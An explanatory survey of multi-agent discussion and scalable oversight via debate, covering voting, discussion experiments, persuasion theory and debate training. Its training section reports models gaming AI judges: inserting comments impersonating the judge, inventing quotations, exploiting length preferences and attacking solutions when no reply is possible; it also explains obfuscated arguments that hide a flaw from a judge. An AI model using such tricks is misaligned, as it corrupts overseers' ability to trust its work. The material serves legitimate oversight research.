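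Copies of one model share their training and their prompt, so unless they have tools, they bring no new data to a discussion. Developers hope the copies will still catch one another's mistakes. A vote over their first answers already averages out noise, so any improvement on that vote has to come from new computation, as when one copy reads another's reasoning and works out something it had missed.

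### Agents that only count answers

Choi and colleagues, whose bound on voting came up earlier, also built a mathematical model of discussion. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. The weights define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of answer probabilities. To respond, the agent draws one set from this distribution and then draws an answer using those probabilities, so its overall chance of giving each answer equals that answer's share of the weight. After reading a round of responses, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each response that gave it, including its own.

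Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each agent's belief in the right answer is 0.6. On average, three of their first answers are right and two are wrong. Adding these counts to the weights gives 6 and 4, so belief stays at 0.6. If four agents answer correctly in a particular discussion, the weights become 7 and 3 and belief rises to 0.7, but if only one does, they become 4 and 6 and belief falls to 0.4.

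The general proof is just as short. Let S be an agent's total weight, p its belief in the right answer, and n the number of responses it reads. Its weight on the right answer is then pS. If the agents it reads have an average belief of p, it can expect np right answers among their responses, so its expected new belief is

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

The agent's belief in the right answer is therefore a martingale. The process is Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour.

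The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This is true of identical agents that all read one another. It can fail when agents are arranged in a ring and read only their neighbours, because after one round they have seen different responses. If the agents start with different beliefs, an individual agent's belief can drift toward the others', but the group's pooled belief doesn't drift as long as all the agents read one another and have the same total weight.

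This result is similar to conservation of expected evidence but much more pessimistic. Conservation still allows a gain toward the truth, which for a calibrated reasoner equals the variance of the new belief divided by the old belief. In the example, the variance after one round is 0.012, so a calibrated reasoner whose belief moved that much would gain 0.02. The agents in the model gain nothing, even from the viewpoint of someone who knows the answer.

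The agents' messages carry no information about the truth beyond what the starting weights contain, because neither the drawing of answers nor the counting depends on which answer is right. The same proof would show that the average belief in the right answer stays flat, whichever answer that was. Yet each agent's total weight doubles from 5 to 10, as it would if the agent had received new evidence. The agents make the same mistake as an overseer who treats a copied report as an independent one.

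The theorem describes agents that count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. Whether language models behave this way is an empirical question.

### Discussion against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues tested discussions among five agents on seven sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B. The discussion column shows the arrangement with the best average, in which every agent read every other agent's responses for two rounds.

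| Test | One agent | Best discussion | Vote without discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 |
| HH-RLHF (predicting which text people preferred) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 |
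| Average | 72.0 | 73.8 | 76.9 |

The vote's three-point lead comes entirely from the 100 arithmetic questions. Over the other six tests, discussion averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. The vote's lead was broader with Llama-3.1-8B: it beat the best discussion on six of the seven tests and averaged 72.4% against 69.9%. Longer discussions did worse. When every agent read every other, Qwen's average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. The centralised version never scored above 67%.

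The theorem predicts that discussion will leave the agents' average accuracy unchanged, but it makes no such prediction about the vote. On four of the tests, the average accuracy of the Qwen agents stayed within about one point from the first listed round to the fifth. Discussion lowered it on the other three, most of all on formal logic, where it fell from 49% to 40%. The agents also seem to have read one another's answers before the first listed round, because they averaged 54% on arithmetic in that round, while a single agent working alone scored 81%.

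Choi and colleagues then changed the rules to see what could make discussion more accurate. In one variant, they used the answer key to lock in any correct answer an agent gave for the remaining rounds. This raised average accuracy to as much as 83.6%, but the extra information came from the key. Two more realistic variants steered the agents toward the majority. In one, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, an agent adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. These variants averaged 74% to 76%, which is better than ordinary discussion but still below majority voting.

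Some of the gains that earlier studies reported may come from how researchers scored the answers. The scoring program has to find the final answer in each agent's text, and it can miss a correct one. With an extraction method from earlier work, discussion scored 75.3% on GSM8K and the vote scored 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to mark their final answers in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and discussion scored 88.7%. In each of their four smaller tests with GPT-4, one round of discussion scored within about one point of the vote.

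### How discussion affects a later vote

Discussion can make the final vote less accurate even if the average agent stays as accurate as before. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If they talk until they all give the same answer, and the average agent is still right 60% of the time, the vote is right only 60% of the time. Accuracy starts to fall before they fully agree. In the example with weights of 3 and 2, a vote after one round of discussion is right 66.7% of the time.

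Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this loss as a smaller effective number of votes. If N agents' answers have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent votes in the bound on the vote's error. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 votes, and five who always agree are worth one.

By the same arithmetic, discussion can do better than voting when the model is usually wrong. If each of the five agents is right 40% of the time, an independent vote between two answers is right 31.7% of the time. Agents who have fully converged are right 40% of the time, although none of them has learned anything. This could partly explain why Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, found that discussion helped more on harder tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, discussion scored 84.7% on GSM8K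 and the vote scored 90.8%, but on the much harder GPQA discussion was slightly ahead, at 33.9% to 33.5%. Their own explanation is that the agents' first answers vary more on harder questions, which makes it more likely that at least one is right.

### When agents weigh what they read

In other theories of discussion, answers don't all count equally. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose one in which each response reflects a hidden concept, such as a way of understanding the problem. An agent that reads its peers' responses updates its belief about the concept by Bayes' theorem, so a response that fits one concept much better than the others has more influence than a vague one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) restates this theory and tries to reconcile it with the martingale result.

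Suppose there are two equally likely concepts. Four responses each fit the wrong concept better by 1.2 to 1, and a fifth fits the right one better by 5 to 1. The odds in favour of the right concept are then 5 / 1.2⁴, or about 2.4 to 1, a probability of 0.71. A vote would choose the wrong concept by four to one. Hu and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, discussion can beat a vote over the initial answers.

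This theory's link to the truth is its assumption that at least one first response fits the true concept better than it fits any other. Without such a response, the theorem gives no guarantee, and a persuasive wrong response would spread through the same mechanism. The wording of the question can make a bad start more likely. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, found that models answered less accurately when a question presupposed something false, such as that science had proved specific health risks from the flavouring MSG. Agents that receive the same leading question are all biased in the same direction from the start. The theory also treats the responses in each round as independent once the concept is known, which is reasonable for the first answers but much less so once agents have borrowed one another's arguments.

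Yoa and colleagues conclude that agents should talk only when there is a good chance of correcting something. In their system, a leading agent answers alone and consults a peer only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest that it is unsure. On MATH-500, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, this scored 87.2%, compared with 86.4% for a vote among seven samples and 74.8% for an ordinary discussion. It beat the vote by only four problems out of 500 but produced about a fifth as much text, which is the more impressive result. Their proof does without the assumption that an agent's belief matches the average of those it reads, so the martingale theorem doesn't apply. That alone doesn't produce a gain, so they also assume that an unsure leader will often enough meet a peer with a good response, and that reading it makes the leader more accurate.

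Zhu and colleagues keep the urn model but let agents state their confidence, and weight each answer by that confidence. If agents with a belief of 0.6 attach a confidence of 0.8 to right answers and 0.5 to wrong ones, the five agents in the earlier example end the first round with an average belief of 0.64. The average rises because confidence now carries information about the truth. It would fall if the agents were more confident in their wrong answers. The theorem requires confidence to track correctness on the question under discussion, and a shared misconception can easily break that condition. In Ding's study of repeated sampling, for example, about half of GPT-4.1's most consistent answers to GPQA questions were wrong.

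Zhu and colleagues also changed how a discussion starts. They drew ten answers and picked five with as much variety as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of discussions that started with at least one right answer from 79% to 91%. Their proof that this helps assumes that discussions with more distinct starting answers are more likely to succeed. A varied start helps only if the agents can recognise a good answer among bad ones. Agents that simply adopt the most common answer would often do worse, because picking unusual answers reduces the share of the most common one, which may well be right.

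Zhu and colleagues trained the models to state and use confidence, with rewards based on known right answers. With both this training and the varied start, Qwen beat the vote on all eight reported test columns, by 0.5 to 7.1 points. Qwen gained 2.6 points on GPQA and 1.0 on ARC, the tests outside the training material. The varied start alone, which needs no training, beat the vote on six of the eight columns for Qwen and five for Llama-3.1-8B, though it used ten first answers for a discussion among five agents.

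### Training agents to criticise what they read

Liu and colleagues add a term for an agent's own judgment of the responses, which they call private critique. After each round, the agent adds the usual counts to its weights, plus some extra weight that it divides among the answers according to that judgment. If it divides the extra weight in proportion to its existing beliefs, those beliefs don't change on average. Its belief in the right answer rises if it gives that answer more than a proportional share.

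In the running example, suppose each agent's critique adds a total weight of 2, of which 1.5 goes to the right answer instead of the 1.2 it would get from a proportional split. The expected new belief is (3 + 1.5 + 3) / (5 + 2 + 5) = 0.625, a gain of 0.025. An equally good critique moves the belief less in later rounds because the total weight keeps growing. Liu and colleagues point out that the agents' answers also become more alike over time. This is a plausible reason why discussions would help in the first round or two and add little after that.

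They trained models to supply this critique. The model answers each problem several times and is then shown, in random order, one solution that leads to its most common answer and one that leads to its second most common. It then writes a final answer and is rewarded if that answer is correct. They trained the comparison model on the same problems with ordinary reinforcement learning, without the paired solutions. The table shows averages over four mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B, with five agents and one round of discussion.

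| Training | Vote on first answers | After discussion | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 points |
| With pairs of conflicting solutions | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 points |

The improvement is large, but it comes almost entirely from the three smaller competition tests. On MATH-500, the largest test, the specially trained model gained only 0.2 points from discussion. The same model also did better with a bigger vote, averaging 65.0% with 32 separate samples on the competition tests and four on MATH-500. Five agents making one revision each produce only ten responses, so discussion may still be the better choice for a developer with a small budget.

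In both training studies, the added information came from answer keys. The models learned something about how right and wrong reasoning differ and could apply it to new questions, which helps an overseer. But the training requires many problems with known answers, and such answers are rarely available for the hardest oversight tasks.

### A model that gained without this training

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some models already benefit from discussion. Qwen2.5-3B behaved much as the urn model predicts, with no upward drift over the rounds, while the newer Qwen3-4B improved. They explain the difference by separating the effects of discussion. It can recover a right answer that some agent had but the vote missed, or produce a right answer that no agent had at the start, but it can also spoil an answer that the vote had right.

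Their best evidence that the discussion itself helps comes from applying the same final step, a vote followed by judging, to the agents' responses after every round. Across four groups of agents and five tests, this procedure scored 76.45% on the initial responses and 78.52% after three rounds of discussion. Since the final step was the same, the two-point difference came from the discussion. At least for these models, this contradicts the assumption that agents mix answers without favouring the truth.

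A second comparison, with roughly equal numbers of responses, overstates the advantage of discussion. Ordinary discussion among copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% on eight tests, and a vote among 20 samples averaged 71.6%. Most of that lead comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which discussion scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven tests, discussion averaged 78.3% and the vote 77.5%.

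Zhao and colleagues also tested what the agents respond to. They took reasoning that led to a right answer and reasoning that led to a wrong one, removed every mention of the answers, and matched the two texts in length. Models gave the right answer much higher odds after reading the correct reasoning than after reading the wrong reasoning. So the content of a message matters, an effect the urn model leaves out. But the result doesn't show that the models can tell good reasoning from bad, because a model that moved equally far toward whatever conclusion the reasoning supported would show the same difference.

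Discussion also removes useful disagreement. In one group of four Qwen3-4B agents, at least one agent initially had the right answer on 84% of questions. After five rounds, that share had fallen to 76%, while the accuracy of the group's vote had risen from 72% to 76%. The agents had adopted some correct minority answers and abandoned others. With OLMo-3-7B, every group tested on MATH-500 ended up less accurate than its initial vote, although in each group, on 3% to 6% of the problems, at least one agent had a right answer that the initial vote had missed.

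### Whether evidence fades as agents talk

An answer can stay right while the reasons for it get worse. Shin (2026) tested for this in *The Reasoning Trap* by having agents check 300 scientific claims against supplied passages. A program split each response into statements and scored how well the passages supported them. In one form of discussion, the agents kept 88% of the accuracy achieved without discussion, but their support score fell by 43%, from about 0.35 to 0.20.

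Shin explains the fall with the data processing inequality. The agents read the evidence E and write their first responses O₀. If they then work only from those responses, the process is a chain,

E → O₀ → O₁ → O₂ → …

and no later set of responses can contain more information about the evidence than O₀ did. The argument is correct for such a chain. It applies to the responses taken together, so a single agent can still learn something from a peer who noticed a passage that it had overlooked.

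The chain no longer holds if the agents reread the evidence. An agent that rereads the passages in the third round may find something that nobody mentioned in the first, and O₃ then depends directly on E. Shin accepts this and excludes any protocol that supplies the evidence again in each round. This excludes a lot of ordinary practice. Choi and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, for example, both repeat the full question in every prompt, including any passage it contains. Shin also extends the argument to models that reason at length on their own, but these models can normally consult the evidence at every step because it stays in their prompt.

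The 43% fall is a useful warning whether or not the theorem explains it. If the agents could still see the passages, they must have stopped using them for some other reason, perhaps because they were answering one another instead. An overseer who tracks only accuracy would miss the decline. Discussions that end in a majority vote scored even lower in Shin's study, at 1.7% of the baseline, but that score is less informative. A bare verdict contains hardly any statements that a passage could support, so it would score near zero even if the agents had read the evidence perfectly.

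In Shin's proposed remedy, one agent asks questions about the reasoning and another rereads the passages to answer them. This restored the support score to 98% of its level without discussion. Rereading therefore prevented the damage, but the longer procedure left the reasoning no better supported than skipping discussion would have.

### People who hold different evidence

Theoretical results support discussion much more strongly when the participants know different things. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann considered two people who start from the same prior beliefs, see different evidence, and update by Bayes' theorem. He proved that if their current beliefs about a claim are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's belief, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, those beliefs must be equal.

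*We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), by John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis, describes how two people might reach agreement. They take turns announcing their beliefs, and each updates on what the other's announcement reveals. If each person has only finitely many possible observations, they agree after a finite number of announcements.

Two reviewers each assign a probability of 0.5 to an answer being correct, then privately receive independent reports that are each right 80% of the time. If both reports are favourable, each reviewer announces 0.8, infers what the other saw, and moves to 0.94. If the reports conflict, they announce 0.8 and 0.2, and both return to 0.5. Either way, they reach the same belief as someone who had read both reports, and the average probability they assign to the right answer rises from 0.68 to 0.76. If they had both read the same report, each could have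 predicted the other's announcement, so the discussion would not have changed their beliefs.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that people have pooled everything they know. In the earlier example, two people each toss a fair coin, see only their own, and want to know whether the coins match. Both announce 0.5, so they agree but learn nothing, although together they have the answer. This happens only because heads and tails lead to exactly the same announcement. If the second person's coin lands heads 60% of the time, the first will announce 0.6 after seeing heads and 0.4 after seeing tails. The second person can then work out how the first coin landed and announce whether the coins match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for almost all prior beliefs, exchanging opinions conveys as much as exchanging the evidence itself. People can avoid the exceptions by reporting what they saw.

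Copies of a model with the same prompt have no private evidence of this kind, but each copy does its own work. If one of five agents finds that 1,022,117 is 1,009 × 1,013 and the other four call it prime, a vote would discard the correct answer. Discussion should settle the matter, provided the other agents check the multiplication. The arithmetic test had some of the easiest answers to check, yet discussion hurt the Qwen2.5-7B agents' performance more there than on any other test.

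## Two models arguing before a weaker judge

In judged debate, two models compete for the approval of a judge who may know much less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check directly. Two copies of a model see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the one who said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Both copies may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, the developer can use the model's answers without holding debates.

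The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, but they also give a mathematical argument that a weak judge might be enough.

### Settling a large question by checking one step

Suppose a judge wants to know how many prime numbers there are up to 1,000. The right answer is 168. The judge can test a single number but has no time to test them all, so the judge asks two models, Alice and Bob. Alice says 169. She must then say how many of those primes lie in each half of the range. There are 95 up to 500 and 73 above it, so if her two figures add up to 169, at least one is wrong. If she says 95 and 74, Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that range in the same way. Each split leaves her with a false claim about a range half as long. After ten splits, her false claim is about a single number,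 and the judge tests it.

The judge has done some addition and one primality test. If the range were extended to 2¹⁰⁰, there would be about 10³⁰ numbers to test but only 100 splits. If Alice had said 168 and split her total honestly, Bob would have had no false claim to point to, so her best strategy is to tell the truth from the start.

Irving and colleagues generalise this example using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They consider a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer questions in the class P. With one model supplying answers, it can settle questions in NP, where every "yes" has a short proof. Each further round of objection and reply extends the range. If the number of rounds can grow with the question's length, the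 judge can settle every question in PSPACE, provided both models play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof uses the fact that any PSPACE question can be turned into a two-player game, where a quick check of the moves determines the winner. The answer to the question is yes exactly when the first player can win whatever the second player does.

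The debate about primes gives the judge no information in Shannon's sense, because the definition of a prime already fixes the count. It adds computation, most of which the judge never sees. Alice and Bob need to know which ranges contain errors, but the judge sees only one path through the ranges. The final test is therefore weak evidence by itself. If Bob had pointed to the lower half, where Alice's figure was right, she could have defended it truthfully to the end, and the judge would have accepted a false total. A judge should believe a surviving claim only if Bob was able to find an error and had every reason to do so.

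The theorem also puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger reward even when its running time is limited. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues found that the number of bits of the transcript the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

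### What one advocate can do

In consultancy, the judge hears from only one advocate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much such an advocate can influence even a judge who reasons perfectly and hears no lies.

In their example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can choose any investigation but has to report its result honestly.

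The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is complete. The prosecutor does best with a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict. She knows the other 40 are innocent. Her average belief in guilt is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the test, but she now convicts 60% of the time.

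| Investigation | Convictions | Right verdicts | Information about guilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 70% | 0 bits |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60% | 70% | 0.28 bits |
| Complete | 30% | 100% | 0.88 bits |

The prosecutor's test carries about as much information as the 80% checker's report in the first section. It also moves the judge toward the truth on average. If the defendant is guilty, for example, the judge's belief in guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Yet she reaches the right verdict no more often than if she had acquitted everyone. A protocol can therefore add information, by every measure this report has used so far, without improving the overseer's decisions.

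A model acting as a consultant is in the prosecutor's position if it can choose which tests to run or which log files to quote but cannot falsify them. Knowing the model's motives does not protect the judge, because the judge in the example already takes the prosecutor's motives into account.

### When an opponent brings out more

If a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal can also order any investigation, the lawyer can ask for a complete investigation of the flagged defendants, which clears half of them. Whenever the judge is uncertain, the side she would rule against can only gain from another test, so one side always wants to continue until she knows the truth. She then convicts 30% of defendants, all of them guilty.

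This argument requires that either side can uncover all the evidence alone, and that the judge can trust what it uncovers. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) shows that when advocates cannot uncover all the evidence alone, competition may leave the judge with less information than cooperation would.

The simplest failure occurs when both advocates lack the same fact. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees it. If the advocates haven't seen it either, their arguments should leave the judge at 50%. Competition can also fail if each advocate holds only half the evidence, like the two people with separate coins in the first section, because neither can reveal the answer alone. And if the judge can't check a statement, one model can say that a log contains an error, the other can deny it,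 and the judge learns nothing.

### Experiments with a hidden text

The early experiments gave debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for greater ability. Irving and colleagues hid images of handwritten digits from the judge, a small image classifier. An honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing real pixels from the image. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the players, it sided with the honest one on 88.9% of the images. That figure dropped to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance.

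Later experiments used written stories. In the design Julian Michael describes in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the experts have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not, and they can show the judge verified quotations from it. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which has an even chance of being wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues found that human judges were right in 84% of debates between people but only 74% of consultancies. Debates between copies of GPT-4 showed no such advantage. Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). With debate, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who had neither the story nor any help.

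Most of the gain in these experiments comes from new data. The judge learns about the story from quotations, and an opponent has a reason to quote the passage that a lone consultant would leave out. Both conditions from the courtroom example hold, since each debater has the whole story and neither can fake a quotation. But an overseer with access to the story could give it to the judge directly. The experiments show that debate can pass on facts, but they leave open whether it helps a judge who already has the facts and can't work out what they imply.

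### Experiments with everything in view

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate both on tasks where the debaters can read a text hidden from the judge and on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge sees the same material as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it reliably beat a judge answering alone only when there was a hidden text. Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant is assigned a side at random, so a judge who always believes it is right only half the time.

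*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, finds that when no information is hidden from the judge, debate helps only if the model criticising an answer is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This fits the idea that the gain comes from new computation, since a critic that is no better at this than the judge has no new computation to offer.

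People who know little about a subject can benefit from debate even when there is no hidden document. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, reports five experiments with 507 participants in total. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. In the main experiment, 92 people each chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with nineteen people switching to the true statement and four switching to the false one.

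Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference of two people. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than it did with debate (58 to 68). An overseer who compared the two protocols by people's confidence afterwards would have chosen the consultant, even though it didn't improve accuracy.

Confusion could explain some of the debate group's improvement, but not all of it. The group started below 50% accuracy, so guessing at random would have raised its score. But those who began with the right general view of the subject improved from 62% to 70%, whereas guessing would have lowered their accuracy to 50%. The group's final accuracy was 57.6%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it may have been no better than chance. The evidence that debate corrected more beliefs than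 it spoiled is much stronger than the evidence that it made people reliable judges.

In a third experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same development. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted more. Letting participants talk to one another after a debate did not improve accuracy further.

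Results for AI judges were much less consistent. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

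Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. The researchers also instructed the judges to start from a correct or a mistaken general view of each subject. With these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but left Claude Sonnet 4's at about 51%.

Panels of AI judges mostly didn't help either. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were 49.0% accurate by majority vote before discussion, but 44.0% accurate when they had to reach a consensus. Seven judges were no better than three. The one exception was seven-member panels that mixed different models and gave each a different persona, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The study can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

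Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most people have never read about the history of supersonic flight, so the debate gave them many new facts. The AI judges had probably seen those facts in training, so the debate could add little for them except persuasion. But because the human participants could not check the debaters' facts, their gain also depended on the honest side sounding more credible.

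### Letting the debaters agree

A debater assigned a fixed position has to keep defending it even after the opponent has shown that it is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. In its protocol, two models look for the point on which they disagree, called the crux, and either can adopt the other's answer after each turn. The judge reads the discussion and gives the verdict.

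The test used 620 difficult questions that exactly one of two models had answered correctly. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |
| *The better of the two models, answering alone* | *64.6%* |

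Debate seems to have raised the judges' accuracy by 30 points, but only to about the 50% they would have scored by picking one of the two proposed answers at random. So on average, the debates helped the judges only by narrowing their options to two. Judges did better with two separate arguments than with an exchange, so the replies seem to have made their task harder. With a stronger judge, GPT-4, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

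The collaborative protocol scored 13 points higher than debate, but the judges contributed very little to that gain. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. The procedure was in effect a discussion between two different models. An overseer who knew which model was stronger would have done slightly better by trusting it and skipping the discussion. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest. If the two had agreed on a falsehood, the judges would have had almost no chance of noticing.

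### Debate as a training method

These experiments measure the judge's accuracy with models that have already finished training. The 2018 proposal was to train models through debate, and the important question for that proposal is whether the model's own answers improve. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters to win arguments about stories the judge couldn't see. This made the judge's verdicts four percentage points more accurate, while training consultants to persuade did not help. But the researchers assigned the answers that the debaters argued for.

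Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose its own answers. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Its main weakness is reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

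In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept tracking correctness for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two.

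Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. On tasks without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. The gain again comes from new computation, because the critic works through the solution and points the judge to its weakest step. With no length limit, the critic won nearly every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, so the researchers held it to between 50 and 150 words. They had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to object almost every time because its reward depended on the solver losing.

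More rounds helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. One critique then made its verdicts more reliable, and a rebuttal from the solver improved them further, though the rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. The critic facing the weakened judge also invented quotations. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* that extra rounds made a judge harder to exploit, although most of the benefit came from a fixed critic.

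Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, ran a similar experiment with smaller models. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was both solver and critic, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The solver's accuracy rose throughout training and exceeded what it reached without a critic. But after about 50 steps, the judge was rejecting more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would first call a solution correct and then attack it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

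Solutions could improve while verdicts got worse because training scored each attempt relative to the average of eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of incorrect ones, and the critic then lowers these rates to 40% and 10%. The judge now wrongly rejects most correct solutions, but a correct attempt still scores 0.3 higher on average than an incorrect one, so training pushes just as hard toward correct answers. A protocol can therefore provide a good training signal even when its individual verdicts are useless to an overseer who has to act on them. Wells and colleagues used only one random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, and describe their results as preliminary.

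### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob can always find the false half. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem, called obfuscated arguments, that arises when a debater in Bob's position can't. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many plausible steps. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which.

For example, a computer can quickly prove that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding its factors, and finding them may be out of reach. Suppose the number is the product of two primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible divisors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and says of each range that it contains no divisor. Bob knows that exactly one of these statements is false, but if he has to challenge one, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right one. He could tell the judge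 that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't simply believe him. In this case the judge could run the quick test, but most disputed questions have no such shortcut.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that the judge can check.

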